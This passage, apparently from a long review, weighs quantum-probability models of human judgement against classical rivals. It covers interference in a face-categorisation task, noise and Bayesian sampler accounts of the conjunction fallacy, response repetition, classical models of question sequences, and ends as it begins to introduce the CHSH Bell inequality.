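Across the first two 2016 experiments, the effect of guessing was 0.035 for likely hostile faces (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.053). The effect is probably real but much smaller than in 2009. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that shorter training weakened it. Robert Nosofsky's replication supports this, since it used longer training and found an effect of 0.11, though with only 18 people.

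The most surprising part of the 2009 result largely disappeared in the second experiment, where students attacked likely hostile faces 60% of the time when they went straight to the decision and 61% of the time after calling them hostile. A classical account can produce the 60% if students who go straight to the decision treat 96% of these faces as hostile, instead of the 76% they call hostile when asked. Murphy and Ross found in 1994 that people often reason from the most likely category alone. But the same habit should have lowered the attack rate for likely friendly faces towards 33%, and it stayed at 37%.

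### The Markov model and its quantum rival

Wang and Busemeyer compare two models built from the same four possibilities: hostile and attack, hostile and withdraw, friendly and attack, friendly and withdraw. In the Markov model, seeing a face puts the person in a "hostile" state with probability p and a "friendly" state with probability 1 − p. Weighing the payoffs then moves the person between attacking and withdrawing with fixed probabilities. Asking for the category only reveals which state the person is in. The attack rate is therefore

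p × P(attack, starting from hostile) + (1 − p) × P(attack, starting from friendly),

whether or not anyone asks. Wang and Busemeyer prove this for any number of states, as long as the same transition probabilities apply on both kinds of trial.

The Markov model does predict a gap on trials where the computer reveals the group, because the computer labels 60% of likely hostile faces as Lorks, while students give that label to about 76%. The "told" columns in the table therefore do not favour quantum theory over the Markov model.

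The quantum model is called the belief-action entanglement model, and Pothos and Busemeyer first built it for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It works in four steps:

1. A face sets a state vector with one coordinate for each possibility. The squares of the two "hostile" coordinates add up to p.
2. If the person categorises the face, the vector collapses onto the two coordinates for that category, which are now equal.
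3. Weighing the payoffs rotates the vector. The rotation depends on how attractive it is to attack a hostile face, how attractive it is to attack a friendly one, and an entanglement parameter γ. This parameter shifts the vector towards pairs in which belief and action agree.
4. The probability of attacking is the sum of the squares of the two "attack" coordinates.

The parameter γ models people's desire for their beliefs and actions to match. If the payoffs have no influence and γ is 1, a vector that starts with four equal coordinates ends with a probability of 45% on each matching pair and 5% on each of the others. Because γ lets beliefs change during the decision, a person can reach "hostile and attack" from either starting category. When the category is left open, the model adds the two contributions before squaring, which produces interference. There is no interference if γ is zero, or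 if the attractions of attacking the two groups are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Each model had five free numbers. Wang and Busemeyer fitted them to the second experiment and used the same values to predict the third. They report the root-mean-square error, which is a typical size for the model's misses, and R², the share of the variation it accounts for:

| Test | Data points | Markov error | Markov R² | Quantum error | Quantum R² |
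|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the second experiment | 12 | 0.024 | 0.99 | 0.061 | 0.97 |
| Prediction of the third experiment | 24 | 0.068 | 0.97 | 0.058 | 0.98 |

Predicting new conditions is the better test, and the quantum model was slightly more accurate on it. Interference had little to do with this advantage, since the model's typical error was larger than the interference effect. The quantum model was closer in the group with 60% rewards, and the Markov model was closer in the group with 80%. Students who had called a likely hostile face hostile attacked it 66% of the time in the 60% group and 75% of the time in the 80% group. The Markov model predicted too large a difference between the groups (55% and 77%), while the quantum model predicted almost no difference (69% and 68%). The quantum model also predicted an interference effect of 0.02 in the 80% group, where there was none.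 When Wang and Busemeyer fitted both models to all 36 data points, the models did about equally well.

An experiment on perception is harder for Markov models to explain. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* describes how people watched moving dots for half a second. On some trials they then chose left or right, and on others they only gave a prearranged response. On every trial they later rated their confidence about the direction. A Markov model predicts the same overall distribution of ratings with and without the choice, even if its transition probabilities change between the two stages. In the experiment, run in 2015, Kvam and colleagues found that making the choice interfered with later confidence.

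### Can anyone predict the interference in advance?

The entanglement model allowed for interference in the face task but did not predict its direction. Wang and Busemeyer obtained the pattern by constraining the parameters. They made γ positive. For faces that looked hostile, they made the attraction of attacking a hostile face outweigh the reluctance to attack a friendly one, and for faces that looked friendly, they made the two balance. These constraints guarantee no interference for faces that looked friendly. The justification is that people feel more entitled to attack someone who looks like an enemy. This is plausible, but nobody measured those feelings separately.

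The sign of the effect can depend on who takes part. Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon asked online workers whether news articles were about shipping, either directly or after first asking whether they were about crude oil. The effect was large and positive among ordinary workers but negative among those with the website's "master" status.

Measured probabilities do not reveal the phase, which *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* calls the main hurdle for the quantum approach. *Brainwave Phase Stability* tries to solve this by calculating the phase from other phases in the same data. For wide faces, subtracting two of them from 360° gives 86°, close to the observed 90°. For narrow faces, the same calculation gives about 38°, but the observed phase is 81°. One close match is weak evidence when there are several phases to combine.

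Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette made a bolder proposal, the quarter law. In their quantum decision theory, the probability of a choice is a classical part plus an interference term q, which is positive for attractive options and negative for unattractive ones. The law says that q is typically about 0.25 in size. One derivation assumes that we know nothing about q except that it lies between −1 and 1, and treats all values as equally likely. Each value then has a density of ½, so the positive values contribute

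∫₀¹ ½q dq = ¼

to the mean, and the negative values contribute −¼. This is a statement about ignorance rather than about how people think. The choice of average also matters, because under the same assumption the average size of q, ignoring its sign, is ½.

Under a second principle, people avoid acting under uncertainty, so q should be negative for taking action. The best-known data fit well. With the two known cases weighted equally, q is −0.235 for buying the Hawaii holiday and −0.275 for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But both results were published years before the law. In the face task, uncertainty made people *more* likely to attack, and the effect was only about 0.035.

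Yukalov and Sornette also tested the law on the conjunction fallacy, using 14 descriptions of people from a 1990 study by Shafir, Smith and Osherson. They reported a mean q of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They assumed that someone like Linda has an even chance of being a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, which makes the classical total 0.5. The average judgement for statements such as "bank teller" was 0.22, so q is −0.28. Without that assumption, the data give only an upper limit for q. The average for the conjunctions was 0.346, so the total is at least 0.346 and q is at most −0.126.

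*The Conjunction Fallacy in Quantum Decision Theory* (2022), which Sornette co-wrote, criticises this earlier treatment. People who judged "bank teller" had not seen "feminist" alongside it, so there is no reason to think they were wondering about feminism. Tversky and Kahneman's rewording, which did raise that question, made the fallacy less common instead of more. The paper replaces the quarter law with a range from −0.3 to −0.1 for highly uncertain choices. The face task does not fit this range either, although a choice with a 54% chance of success is about as uncertain as possible.

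### Classical models of the same results

Nasu and Maruyama trace the puzzle in the Prisoner's Dilemma to a hidden assumption that every uninformed player is already certain of what the opponent did. Comparing these players' 63% defection rate with an average of 97% and 84% relies on that assumption. Their model adds players who are unsure. For example, 10% might be certain that the opponent defected and defect 97% of the time, while another 10% might be certain that the opponent cooperated and defect 84% of the time. If the 80% who are unsure defect 56% of the time, the overall rate is 63%, and the law of total probability holds.

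They prove that a model with three such groups can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, including any that the quantum model produces. The standard quantum model is less flexible, because it cannot produce a defection rate below 81% with these figures. The classical model's fit is therefore less informative. The classical model also does not explain why unsure players should cooperate more than players who are certain either way. Researchers could test it by asking players how likely they think the opponent is to defect, but on the quantum account, asking might change what players do.

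Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, whom Nasu and Maruyama discuss, make a simpler objection. The law of total probability splits cases by what the opponent actually did. Uninformed players can't respond to a move they don't know about, so they defect 63% of the time whichever move the opponent made, and the average is also 63%. Learning of a move is a different event from the move itself, and the law doesn't constrain how people respond to learning of it. The objection is weaker for the face task, where people decide the category themselves.

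For that task, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues propose a classical model in *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, in which people sometimes revise their first impression of a face before acting. The model produces interference if people become less willing to revise their impression after saying aloud that a face likely to be hostile is friendly. Using the attack rates from trials where the computer revealed the group, this reluctance can produce an effect of at most about 0.02 in the second experiment. The observed effect was 0.04, though sampling error could account for the difference.

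Fisher and colleagues report that their model and the entanglement model fit the data about equally well. They also classed the effect in each of the four conditions as positive, negative or absent, which gives 81 possible patterns, and counted how many each model could produce. Both models can produce 27, but the entanglement model's predictions are more concentrated in a few of these, so it is slightly less flexible by this measure. Without Wang and Busemeyer's constraint on likely friendly faces, it can produce all 81.

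A second classical model does make a prediction that no choice of parameters can alter. In *Comparing Classical and Quantum Probability Accounts of the Interference Effect*, Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues (2023) assume that memory follows classical probability but that retrieving memories is noisy. This model, too, can produce every pattern of interference, but it implies what they call the conditional attack probability equality, and they report that existing data violate it. On a natural reading, the equality means that people attack a face in a given category equally often whether they chose the category or the computer revealed it. In Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment, people attacked likely hostile faces 61% of the time after calling them hostile and 69% of the time after the computer revealed that they were.

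The entanglement model avoids this equality because it sets γ to zero when the computer reveals the category, on the grounds that beliefs are then fixed. It predicted 68% and 71% for the same two rates, a difference in the right direction but less than half the size of the observed one.

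## Does noise in ordinary probabilistic reasoning explain people's estimates as well?

People can break the rules of probability by making mistakes in applying them. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, used this idea to build a classical rival to the quantum account of Linda. In their model, as in their account of order effects, people count remembered cases, but here the explanation depends on people sometimes misreading a case.

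Suppose someone wants to know how likely snow is on a random day. The model has three steps:

1. The person calls a number of past days to mind. For someone like Linda, whom nobody has met, the person imagines cases instead.
2. The person checks each day for snow and gets it wrong with probability *d*. This probability is below one half and is the same for both kinds of mistake.
3. The person divides the number of days that seemed snowy by the number of days checked.

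Let P(A) be the true share of snowy days. The person counts a snowy day correctly with probability 1 − d and a snowless day by mistake with probability d. The average estimate is therefore (1 − d)P(A) + d(1 − P(A)), which simplifies to

(1 − 2d)P(A) + d.

So the mistakes pull estimates towards one half rather than cancelling out, because when an event is rare there are many more chances to count it wrongly than to miss it. If the chance of a mistake, d, is 0.1, the average estimate is 0.1 for an impossible event and 0.9 for a certain one. This agrees with an old finding that people avoid extreme probabilities.

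Suppose the true probability is 0.10 for "Linda is a bank teller" and 0.08 for "Linda is a feminist bank teller". With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.18 and 0.164, which are in the right order but only 0.016 apart. If a judge imagines 25 women afresh for each question, a single estimate typically differs from its average by about 0.075, so the conjunction gets the higher estimate about 37% of the time. These judges commit the conjunction fallacy even though they follow classical probability apart from the noise.

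### Sums in which the noise cancels

The model's most distinctive predictions concern sums of several estimates. For example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero in classical probability. When people's average estimates replace these probabilities, each contributes one *d*. Two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the *d* terms cancel, leaving 1 − 2*d* times zero. The combined estimates should therefore average zero, however biased each one is.

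The expression P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) is also zero in classical probability, but it adds two estimates and subtracts only one. This leaves one *d*, so the sum should be positive for every pair of events.

The quantum model instead predicts that all such sums are zero if A and B are compatible. If they are incompatible and the judge always considers A first, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) still equals P(A), because the judge has decided whether A is true before considering B. Only the estimate of B on its own contains an interference term, written δ below. The last column gives averages for nine pairs of weather events, from an experiment described in the next part.

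| Sum, zero in classical probability | Noise model | Quantum model, A always first | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | δ | −0.04 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 0 | 0.26 |
| P(A and B) + P(not A and B) − P(B) | d | −δ | 0.26 |
| P(A) + P(not A and B) − P(A or B) | d | 0 | 0.22 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | δ | 0.22 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(not A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 0 | 0.50 |

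(For the fourth sum, the published figure for wind and cold is 0.56. The other figures for that pair imply 0.29, which the average here uses.)

The noise model fits this column well, with d at about 0.25. The sum in the last row is the second and fourth sums added together, so it is not additional evidence.

In an earlier experiment with 83 students, the first sum averaged less than 0.01, although the students committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. For the nine pairs, it averaged −0.039. Costello and Watts pooled this with a second sum that should also be zero and averaged +0.038, so they reported an overall mean very close to zero. But the sign of the second sum flips if the two events in each pair swap labels, so that result depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. A deviation of 0.04 is still small compared with those in the other rows.

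A very simple mental shortcut can produce this cancellation, although they argue that shortcuts could not. If people answer both "A and B" and "A or B" with the average of P(A) and P(B), the first sum is exactly zero. Averaging does not fit the second row, where it predicts 0.5, about twice the observed value.

### Four experiments

In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher test the noise model against the quantum model in four experiments. The first two reuse the weather data from students at University College Dublin.

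In the first, the 83 students estimated the chance of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland, such as "cloudy", "sleety" and "cloudy and sleety". Half gave a probability, and half said on how many of 100 days they would expect it. Depending on the pair, between 37% and 66% committed the conjunction fallacy. People in Ireland have seen many combinations of weather, so they should treat these questions as compatible. For compatible questions, the quantum model allows fallacies only through occasional chance errors.

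To check whether the questions were compatible, Costello and colleagues compared students who thought A was more likely than B with students who thought B was more likely. If the questions were incompatible, the two groups would consider them in different orders and should give different estimates for "A and B". Only one of the twelve pairs showed a clear difference, and it had the lowest rate of fallacies. The researchers call this test "somewhat indirect", and not finding a difference does not prove that there is none. Still, the high fallacy rates for familiar weather are hard for the quantum model to explain.

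The sums in the table come from the second experiment, which had 66 students after exclusions. The last five sums were positive for all nine pairs, which rules out the quantum model if the questions are compatible. Costello and colleagues argue that the model also fails if the questions are incompatible, because the third and fifth sums would then need opposite signs.

This argument assumes that the judge considers the answers in a fixed order. Busemeyer and colleagues' rule puts the likelier answer first, so the order can change between estimates. In the two-dimensional Linda example, "feminist" comes before "bank teller", but "not a bank teller" comes before "feminist". If A is "feminist" and B is "bank teller", the last five sums are 0.02, 0.34, 0.32, 0.00 and 0.34, and none is negative. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, set the likelier-first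 rule aside as circular, so the signs of the sums do not refute the model as Busemeyer and colleagues stated it.

Pairs of causes and effects allow a cleaner test because the quantum model always puts the cause first. Under the model, a conjunction can then seem more likely than the effect but never more likely than the cause. In the third experiment, 19 students each estimated 45 probabilities about five pairs of future events, such as a rise in Dublin bus fares and an increase in passengers. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 34% of comparisons with the cause or its absence, and in 30% of comparisons with the effect or its absence. In the most extreme case, 17 of the 19 thought "fares do not rise and passenger numbers increase" was more likely than "fares do not rise". The last five sums were again positive for every pair.

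The fourth experiment used a quick ranking task with 100 American online workers, 15 of whom failed an attention check. In one of its six stories, the cause was that Jerry, a 60-year-old electrician, had recently won $10 million in the lottery, and the effect was that he would retire within five years. Across the stories, people ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. When they had called the cause strong, both figures were 17%.

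The last two experiments are good evidence against the cause-first rule but weaker evidence against the likelier-first rule, which predicts that people will rank the conjunction above the less likely event. In Jerry's story, 21% ranked the conjunction above the lottery win and only 6% ranked it above retirement. This fits the likelier-first rule if people think a lottery win is less likely than retirement. A supporter of the quantum model could therefore drop the special treatment of causes, but the model would then lose one of its few advance predictions about which order people use.

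### How much noise is too much?

The noise model also has problems. In its original form, it cannot produce a conjunction fallacy rate above 50%. Even if "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" had the same true probability, noise would make the second estimate higher no more than half the time. Yet 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students made the error.

Costello and Watts first replied that such rates come from flawed tasks, and that better-controlled versions give between 10% and 50%. But their own weather pairs reached 66%. They later proposed that people misread single events with probability d and combinations with a higher probability, d + Δd. If d is 0.1 and Δd is 0.05, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.206, compared with 0.18 for "bank teller", so slightly more than half of the judges commit the fallacy.

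The change makes sense because a combination gives more room for error, but it means the first sum in the table is no longer always zero. The sum becomes −2Δd(1 − P(A) − P(B)), which is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 1.

The extra noise, Δd, also has to be implausibly large in some cases. In this model, the average estimate for a conjunction can exceed the average for one of its parts by at most Δd. Costello and colleagues describe Δd as small and let it range from 0 to 0.1 in their simulations. The gap in the bus-fare example was 0.23, so Δd would have to be more than twice the largest value they simulated.

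Another difficulty is that the sums in the weather experiment imply that people misread about a quarter of their memories, a rate Costello and colleagues themselves call unreasonably high. They reply that the values are skewed, so the most common value, about 0.1, is a better guide than the mean. But the model predicts the mean, whether or not the values are skewed. The model also doesn't allow an average estimate below the rate of noise, yet "sunny and sleety" averaged only 0.18 in the first weather experiment. When Costello and colleagues simulated 10,000 people for each weather pair, the sums averaged 0.19, compared with about 0.25 in the real data. The simulated fallacy rates were closer, differing from the real ones by about seven percentage points on average.

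Students whose sums implied more noise also committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. This supports the model less than it seems to, because a high estimate for "A and B" raises several of the sums and also makes a fallacy more likely, which accounts for some of the correlation.

The model also has to explain the Russian interpreter and similar cases, where fallacies depend on how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. Costello and colleagues say it can reproduce these results for some values of d and Δd, but concede that this is not very convincing until someone gives a reason for those values.

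### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues proposed a second classical account in 2020. In it, people draw a small mental sample without misreading any of it, then correct for its small size, because three snowy days out of three, for example, are poor evidence that it always snows. In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) describe this account as the leading model of its kind.

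If S of the N cases fit, the estimate is (S + β)/(N + 2β). This is the same as adding β imaginary cases that fit and β that do not. With N = 8 and β = 1, an event with a true probability of 0.10 gets an average estimate of (0.8 + 1)/10 = 0.18. The noise model gives the same average with d = 0.1, and in general the two models' average estimates are equal when d = β/(N + 2β).

The sampler produces high fallacy rates by assuming that people draw fewer cases for a combination, which takes more effort to imagine. If they draw four cases instead of eight, their average estimate for a conjunction with a true probability of 0.08 is (0.32 + 1)/6 = 0.22. The two classical models make different predictions about conditional probabilities and the spread of individual answers, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the evidence on both favoured their model.

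Both models require the average estimates for an event and its opposite to add up to 1. That agrees with most earlier research, but not with the data Huang and colleagues later collected.

### The quantum sequential sampler

Huang and colleagues accept that the 2011 quantum model is incomplete and cannot explain the sums that Costello and Watts tested. Their replacement, the quantum sequential sampler, separates what a person believes from the number they report.

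The first stage produces beliefs from ordinary probabilities and one interference parameter, which changes the probability of the less likely event in a pair. When the parameter is zero, the beliefs are classical, but people still consider the likelier event first.

The second stage turns a belief into a rating from 0 to 100. Before any thought, the possible ratings are spread symmetrically around 50. As the person thinks, the rating drifts up or down in small steps, and a stronger belief makes upward steps more frequent. A separate bias, *b*, can favour one direction whatever the question is. After a fixed time, the model gives a probability for every possible rating. To a first approximation, the average rating as a proportion of 100 is

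½ + α(2P − 1) + b,

where P is the belief and α is the strength of its influence. If we write α as ½ − d, this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d + b. The second stage thus does roughly what the noise model does and adds a constant, so that the ratings of an event and its opposite can sum to 1 + 2b.

To test the model, Huang and colleagues recruited Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election and kept 1,162 after exclusions. Each person made 78 judgements about the chances of Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning states in one of two sets: Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single states, combinations using "and" or "or", and conditional probabilities. The researchers had used pilot studies to help choose states likely to produce fallacies.

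People committed the conjunction fallacy in 59% of cases. They also generally overestimated probabilities. Their estimates for an event and its opposite, such as Biden and Trump winning the same state, added up to more than 100% in 72% of cases.

The researchers fitted each model to each person separately. They report the BIC, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each free parameter, so lower is better. They also fitted the models without the "and" questions and used them to predict those answers, then did the same for the "or" questions. The last two columns give the misfit of these predictions.

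| Model | Free parameters per person | Mean BIC | Misfit when predicting "and" | Misfit when predicting "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0 | 718.4 | – | – |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Sequential sampler without interference | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Quantum sequential sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |

The quantum sequential sampler outperforms the Bayesian sampler by 46.4 BIC points and fits 66% of the participants better. A version without interference, in which beliefs are entirely classical, achieves 44.6 points of that improvement. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from how the model turns beliefs into ratings, including by allowing overestimates, rather than from quantum probability.

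Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 people, about half, when chance alone would produce about 5%. It also gave better predictions for 58% of people on the "and" questions and 60% on the "or" questions. These predictions are better evidence for interference than a good fit alone, because the researchers tested them on answers they had left out of the fit. The evidence supports a parameter that lets one estimate depart from the sum of two others, but a classical model with a similar adjustment might do as well.

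Interference also cannot explain the most common fallacy in these data. In 62% of the fallacies, people rated the conjunction above *both* of its parts, which two successive projections can never produce. In the new model, these double errors can arise only in the rating stage. Random variation would also produce some double errors in the noise model, although Huang and colleagues say that model cannot account for them.

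Two of their other objections to the noise model are real difficulties. First, they point to fallacies among events with probabilities above one half, where extra noise should pull the conjunction down faster than its parts and make the error less common. Second, an average estimate of d is far too high for something plainly impossible, such as a flying cat made of cheese. They also argue that a person who reused one sample for every question would never commit the fallacy. This is wrong for the 2012 version of the model, in which people go through the same memories each time and misreadings alone cause the error.

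The Bayesian sampler in this comparison differs slightly from the one Zhu and colleagues proposed. Their version allows only a few possible answers for each sample size, so any rating between those answers would have a probability of zero. Huang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that people report a random draw from their range of plausible values instead of its average. This makes the comparison possible but adds scatter that the original model does not have.

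The quantum sequential sampler has no advantage on Zhu and colleagues' own data, which concern the weather. Its BIC is 1,610 and the Bayesian sampler's is 1,607. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may treat familiar questions about weather as compatible, in which case interference would not help. They also note that participants typed round numbers and answered the same questions repeatedly, which could have distorted the comparison.

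## Could any data rule out every classical model?

Each test so far has compared one or two quantum models with a few classical ones, so supporters of the losing models could always propose better ones. A stronger result would show that no model of a given type can produce a particular pattern of answers. The first such result in this field counted against the standard quantum models.

### Asking the same question twice

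Suppose a pollster asks whether Bill Clinton is honest, then whether Al Gore is, and then asks about Clinton again. Most people would probably repeat their first answer about Clinton. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, showed that projection models cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect. The result challenges the models of Jerome Busemeyer, who was one of the four researchers.

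The example of the happy stranger shows the difficulty. A judge who has just said "employed" would repeat that answer if asked again immediately. But if the happiness question is asked in between, the state vector moves onto the "happy" or the "unhappy" line. Both are 45° from "employed", so the judge repeats the first answer with a probability of 0.5. The judge would be certain to repeat it only if the lines for the two questions coincided or were perpendicular, in which case the order of the questions would not matter.

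The same is true in any number of dimensions. Let P be the projection onto an answer to question A, Q the projection onto an answer to question B, and ψ the initial state vector.

1. After the two answers, the state vector is QPψ, apart from rescaling.
2. If the person is certain to repeat the first answer, this vector must already lie in that answer's subspace. Projecting it there again changes nothing, so PQPψ = QPψ.
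3. If this holds for every initial state, then PQP = QP.
4. An equation between products of projections stays true if we write every product backwards. PQP reads the same backwards, while QP becomes PQ. So QP and PQ both equal PQP, and therefore each other.

The two questions are then compatible, and compatible questions have no order effects. Khrennikov and colleagues assumed only that people repeat their answers for all states close to the initial one, since beliefs vary a little from person to person. *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (2022) improved the proof so that the result holds for any single initial state.

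Physicists also have a more general kind of measurement, whose answers can be noisy. It does not help here, because Khrennikov and colleagues proved that if such a measurement always gives the same answer twice in a row, it must be an ordinary projection.

### Do people repeat their answers?

The argument matters only if people give the same answer when they are asked a question again. Khrennikov and colleagues called this "almost certain" for many questions but could not cite any systematic study. They also gave exceptions, such as a person who says yes to a chocolate bar, then yes to wanting to lose weight, and may well say no when asked about the chocolate again.

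Answers also change when people cannot tell that the question is the same. In an old experiment that the paper reanalyses, 24 observers judged which of two patches of light was slightly brighter. When the left one was brighter, they said "left" 65% of the time. When the same display came up again right after they had said "left" to it, they repeated that answer only 73% of the time.

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran what they believed was the first direct test with opinions. They asked 325 American online workers about 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the country. People rated the first issue on a slider from 0 to 100, then the second, then the first again. They also had to memorise three-digit numbers during the task, which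 was meant to make their ratings harder to remember.

The ratings changed, and Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each person's changes over the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of people and above 15 for another quarter. Ratings of the first issue also agreed less with each other when the two issues in the pair were less closely correlated, as Busemeyer and Wang's quantum model had predicted.

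This is weak evidence against the claim that people repeat themselves. The second time, people read on the screen that they had just thought about the other issue and were asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT", which invites a new answer. People whose opinion hasn't changed may also leave the slider a few points away from where they first put it. The researchers' model predicts that few people will switch from one side of the scale to the other (about 10% in the most extreme case), so a yes-or-no version might have shown very little change.

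The study also had no control group that rated the same issue twice in a row. Busemeyer and Wang left it out because the timing would have differed and people could have remembered their first rating more easily. But this comparison was the most likely to distinguish the quantum model, which predicts perfect repetition, from ordinary measurement error, which predicts some change. Measurement error could also explain the correlations. If people rate an issue inconsistently, their ratings of it will correlate less with each other and with ratings of anything else.

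Eight years later, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, still described the evidence for immediate repetition as very scant. Projection models would fail if people showed order effects and also repeated their answers. Nobody seems to have shown that they do both, although the experiment would be cheap to run.

### Quantum instruments

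Supporters of quantum models revised them before the data came in. In a projection model, one projection determines both the probability of an answer and the state that follows it. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, replaced projections with more general instruments, which specify the two separately. They found some instruments that predict order effects for people who always give the same answer when a question is repeated.

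Their construction is simple enough to follow without the quantum notation. A person has a belief about Clinton and a belief about Gore, each of them yes or no. When asked about either man, the person reports the belief about him truthfully, and then sets the belief about the other man to the opposite. This gives the following answers:

| Initial beliefs | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
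|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Clinton yes, Gore no | Gore yes, Clinton no |
| Only Clinton honest | Clinton yes, Gore no | Gore no, Clinton yes |
| Only Gore honest | Clinton no, Gore yes | Gore yes, Clinton no |
| Neither honest | Clinton no, Gore yes | Gore no, Clinton yes |

People in the first and last rows answer differently depending on the order of the questions. These differences cancel out across the whole group only if the two rows contain equal numbers of people. After the first two answers, the beliefs are already opposite, so further questions change nothing and everyone repeats their answers.

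This model fits the Gallup poll very badly, because everyone in it gives one answer about one man and the opposite answer about the other, while only 22% of people in the poll did. Ozawa and Khrennikov's later model therefore has three types of people. The first type never changes a belief. After answering about one man, the second type sets their belief about the other to the opposite of that answer, as above, and the third type sets it to the same answer.

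This model also satisfies the QQ equality, because the order of the questions doesn't affect whether someone gives different answers to them. The first type does so whenever their beliefs differ, the second type always does and the third type never does. According to Tull and Ozawa, the model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. That is unsurprising, since the modeller can choose how common each of 12 kinds of people is (three types with four possible sets of beliefs), while the poll supplies only six independent figures. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition* (2023) nevertheless presents the model as a basis for modelling other combinations of psychological effects.

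Ozawa and Khrennikov, who wrote that a black cloud over quantum models of cognition had disappeared, repaired the models by giving up the main reason for using them, which was that the two questions are incompatible. In their new model the underlying questions are compatible, and everyone starts with a definite belief about each man. Busemeyer and colleagues note that the model permits superpositions, but that including them does not change its predictions.

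The rules that remain describe how people change their minds, and Tull and Ozawa point out that we can equally well call them a classical model. People of the third type always give the same answer twice, like the repeaters in the classical models of Kellen and colleagues.

### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa then proved, much more generally, that essentially any data from sequences of questions fit some classical model in which answering a question changes the state.

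A lamp with two states, on and off, is enough to show why such models are so flexible. The lamp starts on. To answer question A, someone looks at it and reports whether it is on. To answer question B, they do the same and then press the switch.

- If A comes first, the answers are yes and yes.
- If B comes first, the answers are yes and no, because answering B turned the lamp off.

"Yes to both" has a probability of 1 when A is asked first and 0 when B is asked first, which is the largest possible order effect. The law of total probability also seems to fail, since the answer to A is yes when it is asked alone but no after B. The lamp can also mimic the quantum account of Linda. If it starts off, "no to B, then yes to A" is certain, although "yes to A" on its own is impossible. The lamp also breaks the QQ equality, because the two answers never differ when A is asked first and always differ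 when B is asked first.

The example is consistent with classical probability. It contradicts only the narrower assumption that a question reveals a state without changing it. Tull and Ozawa call models with this assumption Bayesian, and much of the debate has treated the failure of these models as a failure of classical probability in general.

The proof of the theorem uses a state that stores every question and answer so far. For each new question, the model draws an answer using the frequencies observed among people with the same history. Multiplying these frequencies along a sequence gives the observed probability of the whole sequence. The proof requires only that the answer to an early question not depend on which questions come later, which should be true as long as people don't know in advance what they will be asked.

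For the Clinton and Gore poll, the model needs three states: "not asked yet", "just said yes" and "just said no". The chances of a yes are:

| Question | Not asked yet | Just said yes to the other | Just said no to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 53% | 74% | 11% |
| Gore | 76% | 92% | 38% |

This model fits the poll exactly, but only because its six numbers are the poll's results. A similar model with nine states can also represent people repeating their earlier answers, since each state can record what a person said about both men.

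### What is left to compare?

The theorem means that no list of effects in sequences of answers, however long, can make quantum probability necessary. Some models are still better than others. A model that stores the data cannot predict the answers to a new pair of questions, and Tull and Ozawa accept that a quantum model could be the best one if it explained a large set of data with few parameters.

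Suppose pollsters ask ten yes-or-no questions two at a time, in every possible pair and order. By a rough count, the theorem's model needs 190 numbers. These are the chance of a yes to each question when it comes first, and two further chances for each of the 90 ordered pairs. A projection model in four real dimensions, with a plane for each "yes", needs at most 43. The simplest repetition model needs 56, made up of the share of people who favour each answer, the overlap for each of the 45 pairs, and one rate of repetition.

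Fitting all the polls would be evidence for either of the smaller models, and stronger evidence if the modeller had estimated its parameters from some pairs and predicted the rest. The successful test of the QQ equality came close to this, but it covered only one consequence of the projection models.

Tull and Ozawa see a case for considering only models in which the probabilities of the answers also determine how the state changes. Projection models have this property, which makes them simpler. But the quantum models in this class cannot combine order effects with repeated answers. Tull and Ozawa suggest looking for an intermediate class, and say that the best explanation may be a classical theory that is "quantum-like" only because answering a question disturbs the state.

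### Why is a Bell test stricter?

Classical models of question sequences are so flexible because the first answer can influence the second. A Bell test removes this influence by asking two questions at once about two things that are supposed to be separate.

Suppose people watch a video and answer one question about the sound, either A or A′, and one about the picture, either B or B′. In the classical models under test, the mental states for sound and picture can be correlated in any way, but the answer about the sound may depend only on the state for sound and on which sound question was asked. The same goes for the picture.

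Write E(A, B) for the share of people who give the same answer to A and B minus the share who give different answers. The CHSH inequality, which Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969, concerns the sum

S = E(A, B) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′) − E(A, B′).

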